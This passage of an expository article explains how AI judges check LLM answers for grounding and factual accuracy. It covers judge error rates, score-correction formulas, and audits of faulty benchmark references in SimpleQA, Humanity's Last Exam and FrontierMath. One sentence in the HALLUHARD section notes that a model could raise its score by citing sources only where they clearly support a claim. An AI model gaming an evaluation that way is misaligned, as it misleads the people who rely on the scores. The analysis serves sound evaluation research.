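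In version 1, a response failed this test only if all three judges agreed that it didn't answer the request. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to filter out the worst responses while keeping the focus on grounding. The filter lowered models' scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. It probably let many evasive answers through, since each judge alone appears to have missed well over half of them in validation.

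The LiveRAG competition dealt with the same problem by also comparing answers with a reference answer. In one of its two sessions, the teams with the highest and lowest correctness scores (1.23 and 0.53 on a scale from $-1$ to 2) had the same support score, 0.656. A system can stay close to its passages even if they are the wrong passages or it leaves out what the user asked for.

### Judging the whole answer at once

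A judge can also read the entire source and the entire answer and return one verdict. This is simpler and keeps every claim in context. Jacovi and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 400 human-labeled responses, most of which were grounded. The table shows their basic whole-response prompt and the sentence-by-sentence prompt described above.

| Judge | Whole response: false acceptances | Whole response: false rejections | By sentence: false acceptances | By sentence: false rejections |
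|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 7% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 4% | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 1% | 32% | 17% |

With the whole-response prompt, two of the judges passed nearly everything. Checking sentence by sentence lowered GPT-4o's plain accuracy from 85% to 81% but raised its balanced accuracy from 0.53 to 0.75. A long response is usually mostly right, and a judge that forms an overall impression can easily overlook one bad sentence.

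The sentence-by-sentence prompt also tells the judge to be very strict, so checking each sentence separately may not explain all of the improvement. Jacovi and colleagues tested another sentence-by-sentence prompt without that instruction, and the three judges' false acceptance rates were 47%, 69% and 53%, in the order of the table. Checking each sentence separately therefore seems to account for roughly two thirds of the improvement. The benchmark used the strict prompt for Gemini and GPT-4o. A different prompt worked better for Claude, which rejected more than a third of the grounded responses when given the strict one.

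### What version 2 changed

Version 2 kept the documents and requests but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly modified the judge prompt. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 responses with human ratings and selected them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for grounded responses and the F1 score for ungrounded ones. This average gives both groups equal weight, even though ungrounded responses are rarer. The table's figures for the share of ungrounded responses flagged are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Cheng and colleagues report.

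| Judge and prompt | Ungrounded responses flagged | Grounded responses passed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 28% | 79% | 53.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 15% | 99% | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 29% | 88% | 59.7 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 28% | 93% | 61.8 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 68% | 73% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 49% | 83% | 65.3 |

The new judges catch many more ungrounded responses, but they also fail more grounded ones than two of the three old judges did. For GPT-5, changing only the prompt raised the share of ungrounded responses flagged from 28% to 68%, but lowered the share of grounded responses passed by 20 percentage points. Some of the gain came from greater strictness, but balanced accuracy also rose from 0.60 to 0.70, so the judge became better at telling grounded responses from ungrounded ones. The new prompt doesn't suit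 every model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's macro-F1 fell from 63.4 to 51.3 with it.

The three old judges each scored about 70 on version 1's test set. They may have scored lower here because the newer responses contain subtler errors, or because the old prompts, which Jacovi and colleagues chose using the first test set, suited that set unusually well.

Errors this large affect how to read the leaderboard. If the two new judges made mistakes at the same rates there, a model whose responses were always grounded would score about 78%, and one whose responses were never grounded would score about 42%. In Cheng and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on this part, 74.2%, while o3 scored 36.2%, which is below the 42% expected from a model that is never grounded. So the error rates must differ from model to model, and a single formula can't correct the scores.

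### Small trained checkers

Some systems replace the prompted judge with a small model trained only for this check. This is usually an entailment model, which learns natural language inference from labelled pairs of texts. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) describes using the source or a retrieved passage as the premise, a claim from the answer as the hypothesis, and the model's probability of entailment as the measure of support. Whoever runs the check still has to choose how high that probability must be for a claim to pass.

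Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) is a detector of this type. Tamber and colleagues report that Vectara has used it for its summarisation leaderboard since 2023. Tamber and colleagues have since added FaithJudge, a judge prompted with examples of hallucinations marked by human annotators. MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced in 2024, has 770 million parameters and was trained on synthetic examples. According to the overview *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, it matched GPT-4 at fact-checking for a four-hundredth of the cost.

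A prompted judge follows written rules, so its operator can tell it to ignore greetings or to accept simple arithmetic. A trained checker instead learns what counts as support from its training examples, so changing that usually means retraining it. It also doesn't explain its verdict or quote the passage it relied on. But it is cheap and fast, which matters if a company wants to check every claim in every answer.

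Jacovi and colleagues chose prompted judges because existing specialised classifiers either could read only short texts or couldn't do the reasoning the check requires. A checker that can't read the whole document has to be given it in passages, and can then again miss support that is spread over two of them.

### When the checker has to find the source

The systems described so far are given the source text. When a model answers an open question from memory or after searching the web, the checker must first work out which text to compare the answer with. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) solves this by instructing the model, with every question, to support factual claims with citations in the text. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions from another language model playing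 the user.

For the three subjects other than programming, the judging system extracts claims that contain both a citation and some content attributed to it. It then searches the web for up to five rounds, stopping when it has enough evidence. In each round it opens up to two web pages and one PDF, and it reads their full text instead of the short search-engine extracts.

An older method, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), relies on those extracts. Fan and colleagues point out that the decisive passage may be in a table, a footnote or a later section, so SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous extract can also make a false claim look right. Even when the full text is available, the judge reads only the blocks that the system selects as most relevant, up to about 1,500 words, so it can still miss a passage ranked too low.

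The judge decides whether the cited work exists and is the right one, and whether it supports the claim's content. A claim counts as a hallucination if either test fails. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper to support the statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time. A check that only confirmed that the paper exists would pass this claim. On about 120 claims, the system agreed with human annotators on 88% of its verdicts about content, compared with 82% for SAFE.

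For programming answers, the judge reads the whole response and gives it a single verdict, failing it if it finds an invented package, import or function call. If the judge saw only a call to a function that the response defines elsewhere, it would search the web, find no such function and report a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues check five randomly chosen claims per response to save money. They argue that this also keeps models comparable when one writes fewer and less informative claims than another. Sampling stops long responses from dominating the total, but it doesn't correct for a model that makes only safe claims, because all five sampled claims will be safe. Statements without a citation aren't scored, so a model could improve its result by citing sources only where they clearly support the claim.

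The February 2026 paper tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning averaged 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. The rates for single subjects are easier to interpret, because the averages count hallucinations as a share of claims in three subjects but as a share of whole responses in programming.

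On the research questions, search fixed most of the wrong or missing references, but the cited work still failed to support many claims. The share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong or missing reference fell from 28% to 6%, while the share whose content the cited work didn't support fell from 74% to 52%. For Opus 4.5, reference failures fell from 39% to 7% and content failures from 84% to 30%. Fan and colleagues suggest that content failures persisted because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could find but not open.

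## What the checks cannot show, however able the judge

A judge that never misread a text and always followed its instructions would avoid most of the mistakes described so far. Its verdicts would still leave some questions open, because answering them requires texts or facts that the judge is never given.

### Same input, same verdict

Someone asked a retrieval system what it usually costs to add a storey to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they gave no basis for an estimate, although one gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave a judge this reply without the passages, and in three runs the judge found nothing wrong. Declining to guess would have been right if the passages hadn't mentioned cost. The same judge flagged the reply once it had the passages.

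The reply reads the same whether the passages are silent on cost or give a price, yet it should pass in one case and fail in the other. Kumar and colleagues turn this into a condition on what a judge must receive. Let $w$ be the material that an answer has to respect, $a(y,w)$ the correct verdict on answer $y$ given that material, and $h(w)$ whatever part of the material reaches the judge. Then $h$ is adequate if

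$$h(w) = h(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(y,w) = a(y,w') \quad \text{for every } y.$$

If $h$ maps two situations that call for different verdicts to the same input, a judge that gives one verdict for both is wrong in one of them. A judge that randomly rejects this input with probability $r$ rejects a share $r$ of the bad cases and passes a share $1-r$ of the good ones. Its balanced accuracy on these cases is $(r + 1 - r)/2 = 0.5$ for any $r$, so using a stronger model, which may change $r$, doesn't improve it.

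The general principle is the data-processing inequality: processing a signal cannot add information about where the signal came from. If the state of the world $W$ affects the verdict $V$ only through the judge's input $X$, then

$$I(W;V) \le I(W;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

The inequality sets a ceiling, which may be well above chance. A judge without the source may still catch some errors, because an invented claim can look suspicious on its own, for example if it contains an oddly exact figure. A judge with the source needs just the parts that can affect the verdict. More text can raise the ceiling, but the judge may still overlook the relevant sentence. The word "only" matters because facts can also reach the verdict through the judge's training, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a second channel, though a partial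 and unreliable one. They tested judges without the source but did not estimate mutual information or present their results as a measurement of the ceiling.

The same argument applies to mistakes in the reference answer. In the museum example, a judge receives the question, the reference "1998" and the candidate "1998". Its input is the same whether the museum opened in 1998 or in 1996, so the comparison can't reveal that the reference is wrong.

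*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves a formal version of what the museum table illustrates about checking against sources. Whether an answer is grounded depends only on its claims and on what follows from the authorised evidence, and neither groundedness nor truth implies the other.

This independence is logical rather than statistical. If most sources are right, most grounded answers will be true, which is consistent with the theorem. But checking answers against the sources can't show whether most sources are right.

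### The premises behind each verdict

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, its verdict alone does not show whether an answer is true or false. The table lists the further assumptions needed to draw either conclusion.

| Verdict | Conclusion a reader may want | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | The answer is factually correct | The reference is true, current and answers the same question, and the rest of the answer adds no error |
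| Doesn't match the reference | The answer is wrong | The reference covers every acceptable answer |
| Grounded in the source | Every claim is true | The source is true, current and applicable to the case |
| Not grounded in the source | Some claim is false | The source is right and contradicts a claim, or is so complete that anything missing from it is false |

A reference may no longer answer the question it is paired with after someone edits the dataset. Suppose someone changes "When did the museum open?" to "When did the museum's present building open?" but doesn't update the reference. An answer with the old date would match the reference and be wrong. Even a correct reference can only be used to check the facts it contains. In the Assam example, the judge could pass an answer without anyone having checked the extra date in it.

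A correct reference is enough to confirm an answer that agrees with it, but rejecting an answer that differs requires knowing that no other answer is acceptable. If a question asks who holds the world marathon record and the reference names only the men's record holder, an answer that names the women's record holder is marked wrong, although the question allows both.

Time affects both checks. Rashkin and colleagues define attribution for a sentence read at a particular time, because the meaning of a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when someone reads it. His death in November 2001 supports the sentence for a reader in 2021, but not for one in 2010. The source can also go out of date. A staff page last updated in 2019 may still name a director who has left, and an answer that repeats the name can pass.

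A source can also be true and current but apply to a different case. Suppose a medicine leaflet gives the adult dose as 400 mg, and a parent asks about a five-year-old. An answer that gives 400 mg as the adult dose is grounded and true, but does not answer the parent's question and could do harm. Rashkin and colleagues assume that a real system may select sources for their trustworthiness, which is reasonable if someone does select them.

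An ungrounded claim is usually just one that the source doesn't cover, like the architect's name in the museum example. Complete sources are an exception. If a passenger list is accurate and complete, an answer that puts an unlisted person on the flight is false as well as unsupported.

### Omissions

A groundedness check can't show that an answer includes everything important, even if the source is perfect. If the source supports every claim in an answer, the answer will still pass after a claim is deleted, provided the remaining claims keep their meaning. For example, a summary of a medicine leaflet can omit the warning about a dangerous interaction and still pass.

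*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) notes that widely used factuality measures, including FactCC and FActScore, mainly evaluate the information present in a text. Some judges are instructed to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt of a judge used in production to check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. The prompt tells the judge not to treat information missing from the note as an error or flag it. Another version counts clinically significant omissions, such as a missing allergy or medication, as errors. The judge then also has to decide which facts matter to the patient's care, which is a different task from checking whether the transcript supports a sentence.

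Measuring omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain, and for most questions no complete list exists. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 race data. Models explain decisions such as when a driver stopped for new tyres, and the timing data supply every fact that a good explanation should cover, including the laps of the stops and the finishing position. In the paper, precision is the share of a model's claims that the data support, and recall is the share of the relevant facts that the model states correctly.

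Precision and the harmonic mean of precision and recall ranked the models differently in all three languages tested. The most extreme case was in Portuguese, where grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six models (0.89) but stated only 46% of the relevant facts and came last on the combined score. Claude-sonnet-4-6 had the lowest precision (0.82) and came first. However, grok-4.3 led the next model in precision by only 0.001, and in English it came first on the combined score, although a content filter had removed about a third of its English examples. When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact they could support, average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

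*COVERAGE-TRACE* looks for omissions by changing one chosen fact in the source and measuring how much the support for an unchanged summary shifts. If the summary left the fact out, the change should make little difference. This avoids having to find the fact in the summary, but someone still has to choose which facts to test. A full-length reference answer can also expose omissions, but only of things its writer thought to include.

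### How grading errors distort a score

Real judges do make mistakes, and these distort a score in a predictable way. Let $p$ be the share of a system's answers that are truly correct, $s$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In Gupta and Joshi's notation, $s = 1 - \rho^-$ and $f = \rho^+$. The expected pass rate is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f.$$

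If $s$ is greater than $f$, solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language-model judges. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

For a judge with only reference answers to go on, Feng and colleagues measured $s = 0.802$ and $f = 0.027$, using human fact-checks as the standard. With these rates, a system that is right 80% of the time gets an expected score of

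$$0.8 \times 0.802 + 0.2 \times 0.027 = 0.647,$$

or about 65%. Putting 0.647 into the correction gives $(0.647 - 0.027)/0.775 = 0.8$ again. A system that is right 70% of the time scores about 57%, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.75. When the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, every gap shrinks by the factor $s - f$. The better system still comes out ahead on average, but the difference is harder to detect. If each system answers its own random sample of questions, detecting this gap takes about twice as many questions as it would with a perfect judge.

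The score can also be too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that a judge overstates accuracy when $p$ is below $f/(f + 1 - s)$ and understates it above that point. The threshold is 12% for the judge in the example, so that judge understates the accuracy of nearly every useful system. For a more lenient judge with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, the threshold is 75%, and a system that is right half the time scores 60%.

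The correction depends on accurate estimates of $s$ and $f$, which have to come from human-labelled answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that, for the lenient judge and a pass rate of 30%, a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 labelled answers, even with an unlimited number of test questions. If annotators label answers by comparing them with the same references the judge uses, the corrected figure estimates how many answers match those references. To estimate how many answers are true, the annotators have to check the facts.

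### When the errors differ between systems

A judge may not make mistakes at the same rate for every system. Suppose system A is right 80% of the time and system B 75%, but B's answers are worded more like the references. The judge accepts 80.2% of A's correct answers and 90% of B's, with $f = 0.027$ for both. A still scores 64.7%, but B scores

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.027 = 0.682,$$

so the worse system leads by 3.5 points. Any acceptance rate above about 85% for B's correct answers would have reversed the ranking.

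Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. The net error in a system's score is

$$b = f(1-p) - (1-s)p,$$

and the measured gap between two systems differs from the true gap by $b_A - b_B$. If A is truly better, the ranking reverses when $b_B - b_A$ exceeds $p_A - p_B$. A judge's overall accuracy can't rule this out, because it says nothing about how the errors divide between the systems.

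Crayton applied the rule to different prompts for the same models. The models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer checked the answers for invented claims. The scorer had an F1 of 0.916 in one audit, but on 300 matched cases it measured a 9.3-point difference between two prompts where a separate language-model rater measured 2.3. This is evidence that the scorer distorted the comparison, although the rater was not human and none of the comparisons changed direction.

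Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which two judges reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. For the first judge, $s - f$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The case shows how badly a comparison can go wrong, but because these judges were far less reliable than the one in the worked example, it doesn't show how often this happens.

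Correcting both systems with the same $s$ and $f$ made the comparison worse. The correction divides the measured gap by $s - f$, which enlarged a gap that already had the wrong sign. Dividing −12.7 points by Qwen's $s - f$ of 0.38 gives about −33, the figure Fiedler reports. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. With a judge this weak, most of the information comes from the labelled answers.

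### Judges that use their own knowledge or search the web

A judge can use knowledge from its training as well as the texts in its prompt, and designers can let it search for more. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues for judges that gather evidence before reaching a verdict. It points out that a judge with a fixed prompt may lack the document it needs, such as the current prescribing information for a drug. The judges in the survey can retrieve a document or run a program and read the result, and some use that result to choose the next check.

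This is an improvement if the aim is to find out whether an answer is true. A judge that finds the museum's founding records can discover that the reference answer is wrong, which comparing the answer with the reference could not show. But the same-input argument still applies to the larger input. If every page the search returns repeats the leaflet's mistake, the judge gets the same input as it would if the museum really had opened in 1998. Like any other source, the new pages also have to be true, current and applicable.

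Feng and colleagues built a grader that illustrates this. It searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the candidate answer can't influence the search, and turns the retrieved passages into a short note of the facts. The grader relies on the note when an answer doesn't match the references. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a loosely worded or wrong note can support a wrong answer, and that Wikipedia may have changed since the time the question refers to. Running a program gives an observation instead of another person's statement, but the reader still has to assume the test covers the behaviour that matters.

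When a judge relies on what it learned in training, its belief acts as an unwritten reference answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a judge can't reward a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself, and finds that judges underrate models that are more accurate than the judges are. The share of correct answers the judge accepts then varies between systems, which can reverse their rankings. The judge's belief is also harder to check than a web page, because nobody can look up its source.

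Outside evidence also changes what the verdict means. If a judge checking a clinical summary passes a statement because it found support outside the patient's notes, the doctor can't tell from the pass whether the notes support the statement. To avoid this, the judge could give separate verdicts on whether the notes support the statement and whether it is true, with the evidence for each.

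## How often reference answers and sources are wrong, incomplete or out of date

Several teams have rechecked the reference answers in well-known benchmarks. The share of items they found faulty ranges from about 3% in one set of trivia questions to 42% in a set of very hard mathematics problems. There is less evidence on sources, but it includes an experiment with deliberately false passages and an argument about legal sources that are genuine but don't apply to the case.

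### SimpleQA's reference answers

Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA's questions before releasing them. ChatGPT classifiers flagged draft questions that left out a unit, allowed more than one answer or had an answer that could change, and the question writers revised these. A second person answered each question independently and judged whether it had a single answer that would stay the same. The supporting pages had to come from at least two websites.

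A third person then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader had wrongly failed 15, another 7 were incomplete, and 6 contradicted the page the person had cited. The remaining 28 were marked wrong because of real faults in the data, which gives the estimate of about 3%.

Many of these faults came from ambiguous questions, disagreement between reputable sources, or questions with two right answers, rather than from plainly false reference answers. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, but the reference gives only one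 of those years, so a model that correctly gives the other is marked wrong.

The estimate is probably a little low. It counts a reference as faulty only if the third person disagreed with it, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. If all three people read the same mistaken article, they would have agreed on a wrong answer.

### What the SimpleQA Verified clean-up changed

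*SimpleQA Verified* describes a second check, by researchers at Google. They cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000, mostly for reasons other than errors. They first dropped questions that shared a web page or closely resembled each other (119 asked when a Colombian municipality was founded), questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers, and questions of overrepresented types. They then looked for doubtful references among the remaining 1,218.

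The researchers compared each reference answer with the linked pages and with the answers of several models that could search the web. For non-numeric answers, they removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and corrected answers and links where they could. For numeric answers, a model that could run code checked whether the values in all the sources were within 5% of the reference, and the researchers removed the questions that failed.

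| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check for conflicts | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Non-numeric conflicts removed or corrected | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Numeric conflicts removed | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Numeric references rewritten as ranges | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easiest questions removed | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The two conflict checks removed 145 questions, or 12% of the 1,218. This doesn't mean that 12% of SimpleQA's references are wrong. Conflicting sources don't prove that the reference is the one in error, and the researchers had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. Selecting for difficulty also selects for bad references, because a model that knows the true answer fails a question whose reference is false. Suppose 3% of questions have a wrong reference, and models fail all of these but only 20% of the sound ones. If a benchmark keeps only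 the questions that models fail, the share with a wrong reference rises to

$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.2} \approx 13\%.$$

The original SimpleQA used a milder filter of this kind, in which writers could keep a question only if at least one of four model answers was wrong.

The numeric ranges described earlier added 1.9 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same questions, or about 20 answers. The gain came from the new reference text and the matching change in the grader's instructions, not from any improvement in the model. It is more than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 on the finished benchmark (55.6 against 52.3), though the ranges presumably helped GPT-5 too.

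Finally, the researchers removed 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which brought the score back to 55.6, close to the 55.1 on the original SimpleQA. Someone who compared only those two scores would conclude that the faulty references had made no difference.

### Expert-level benchmarks

Reference answers are harder to check when few people can answer the question. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Outside experts reviewed each question with its answer and worked solution, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They confirmed 668 items without changes, repaired 1,143 and couldn't settle 689.

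Only 27% of the exam passed unchanged. The share with wrong answers is smaller than the remaining 73%, because many of the unsettled items may be fine and some repairs affected only the worked solution, which graders don't use. Depending on the subject, about 70% to 97% of the answer defects were incorrect answers rather than vague, incomplete or badly formatted ones.

One repaired question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect if both are the same model. The old reference answer was "less than 1", because rounding errors on a graphics chip can make the two computations differ. The new one is exactly 1, as the algorithm implies. The old answer is arguably true of real hardware, so the verdict on a candidate answer depended on whether the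 reference accounted for rounding errors, and a careful expert could reasonably do either.

On the text-only items whose question or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models gained between 30 and 40 points. On all text-only items, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43%. No model overtook another, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Some of the gain may reflect how Zhai and colleagues found the errors. They treated disagreement between the models and the reference as a sign of a possible error, so they were more likely to catch a wrong reference answer when the models disagreed with it than when the models gave the same wrong answer.

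FrontierMath, a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, had a similar share of faults. A notice dated 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a new version, released a month later, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. These counts include both faulty questions and faulty answers. Models submit their answers as short programs that return a number or formula, so the errors did not come from a language-model judge misreading prose.

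### Correct answers that the references miss

SimpleQA's writers tried to write questions with only one possible answer. Older question sets are less strict about this, and their references often omit other correct answers. Feng and colleagues used EVOUNA to measure how often this happens. EVOUNA contains answers from five systems, including GPT-4 and New Bing, to questions from the Natural Questions and TriviaQA benchmarks. Each answer comes with a list of references and a label for whether it agrees with them.

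They sampled 998 answers, about half of them marked incorrect in EVOUNA, and had people label 400 for factual correctness. The 400 included all 167 answers on which their own grader disagreed with a reference-based judge, plus 233 drawn at random from the rest. They weighted the results to represent the full sample. Two annotators looked up the facts for each answer without seeing the references. The annotators agreed well on the random answers (kappa 0.85) but only moderately on the disputed ones (0.50), and a third person settled the differences.

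About 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong. A match with the reference answer was therefore strong evidence that an answer was true, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was false.

Some references were out of date. One list gave only Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, so "Columbus" was marked wrong. Other references were narrower than the question required. For a question about where in Australia Dame Edna Everage comes from, the reference was "Moonee Ponds", which did not allow "Melbourne". In an earlier audit of 52 questions, Feng and colleagues found that 11 reference lists were partly wrong. One question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the reference gave only the end.

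They then compared eight existing graders with the human labels. Exact match, token F1 and containment compare strings, and containment passes any answer that contains a reference. BEM and PEDANTS are small trained classifiers. The other three are language-model judges that are given only the references and return a five-point grade, a score from 0 to 1, or a yes or no. In the table, lenient error is the average score a grader gives wrong answers, and strict error is how far its average score for correct answers falls below full marks. For a yes-or-no grader, these are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Balanced error is the mean of the two.

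| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 |
| Judge, five-point | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Judge, 0–1 score | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Judge, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm (new) | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

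Exact match hardly ever accepts a wrong answer, but it fails four fifths of the correct ones. The trained classifiers fail far fewer correct answers, but they give wrong answers about a third of full marks or more. The three judges do much better overall, but they all still withhold 16–20% of the credit that correct answers deserve.

Errors in reference answers matter more as systems improve. At its measured error rates, the yes-or-no judge would fail about 24% of the answers from a system that is right 95% of the time, and about four fifths of those failed answers would be correct. A developer who read the failed answers to find the system's weaknesses would mostly find faults in the references.

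### Looking up the facts after a mismatch

FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues built in response, accepts answers that match the references. This is reasonable, because people judged 98% of those answers correct. If there is no match, FactForm uses the Wikipedia note described earlier. To write the note, a model runs up to three searches, keeps about 4,000 characters of text and summarises the relevant facts in at most six sentences. The passages were inconclusive for 212 of the 998 questions.

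The judge fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the entries into a score. An answer that matches the reference scores 1. Otherwise, it scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, an answer vaguer than the reference scores 0.85, a partial one 0.6, and a different one at most 0.75, depending on the judge's assessment from its training. A false statement about exactly what was asked cuts the score to a quarter. The judge's overall estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct then makes up 10% of the final score.

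Compared with the yes-or-no judge, FactForm cut strict error from 0.198 to 0.082 but raised lenient error from 0.027 to 0.073. Support from the note is less reliable than a match with the reference answer, as only 81% of the answers the note supported were correct. For example, one system answered 9 when asked which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale. The reference answer, 8, was right, but FactForm accepted 9 because the note loosely described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9.

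FactForm's improvement came more from the form and the judge's own knowledge than from Wikipedia. Without the Wikipedia note, its balanced error was 0.087, still well below the yes-or-no judge's 0.112. These results are for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, and FactForm showed no advantage with GPT-6.1 Terra. On the 285 answers that every method scored with Terra, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071, compared with about 0.05 for the plain judges, though the difference could be due to chance.

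At list prices, grading an answer twice with FactForm cost about $0.0034, compared with $0.0008 for a plain yes-or-no judge. That is about four times as much, though still only $3.40 per thousand answers, and FactForm adds little benefit if the references are complete. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the yes-or-no judge was more accurate than FactForm.

### How bad labels can reverse a decision

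Developers also use correctness labels to decide when a system should withhold an answer. A model can output a probability that its answer is correct, but this confidence is often too high, so developers use labelled answers to fit formulas that adjust it. They then keep the formula with the lowest Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the adjusted confidence and the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

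Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to fit and choose rules for adjusting a model's confidence, then compared the chosen rules with the unadjusted confidence on 141 other answers. The rules improved the Brier score by 0.239 when exact match labelled those answers, but worsened it by 0.103 (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.166) when humans did. Exact match had marked 48 of the 115 correct answers wrong and none of the 26 wrong answers correct, so each of its errors gave lower confidence a better score.

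For one correct answer, the unadjusted confidence was 1.00 and the adjusted confidence 0.72. With the right label, the squared errors are 0 and about 0.08, so the unadjusted confidence is better. Exact match labelled the answer wrong, which changes the squared errors to 1 and about 0.52 and makes the adjusted rule look much better. For two rules $a$ and $b$ with confidences $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$ on answer $i$, a grader that gives scores $s_i$ when the human labels are $Y_i$ shifts the difference between their Brier scores ($a$ minus $b$) by

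$$-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{ai}-p_{bi})(s_i-Y_i).$$

A grading mistake has no effect where the two rules agree. Mistakes in the same direction add up when the same rule gives the lower confidence each time.

If the system withheld answers with a confidence below 0.8, it would withhold 57 more correct answers out of every 100 answers with the chosen rules than with the unadjusted confidence, but only 8 more wrong ones.

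But the evidence for the reversal is limited. On 144 answers to new questions, the chosen rule was worse by only 0.017, and the interval included zero. On the first set of answers, using language-model judges led to the same choice of rule as using human labels. On the second set, using judges that saw only the references led to the choice of an adjusted rule, but all the rules scored nearly the same on that set.

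### False passages as sources

A false source can mislead both the system that writes an answer and the judge that checks it. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case with 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. For each question, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the most common misconception as its only retrieved passage. With a standard retrieval prompt, the model answered 15% of the questions correctly.

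If the passage states that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the answer "yes" is grounded but false, as "1998" was in the museum example. A model that answers "no" from its own knowledge is correct but should fail a groundedness check. Scoring this test by groundedness would reward the model for repeating the misconceptions. Chen and colleagues scored only correctness, and some of the other 85% may have been hedges or refusals.

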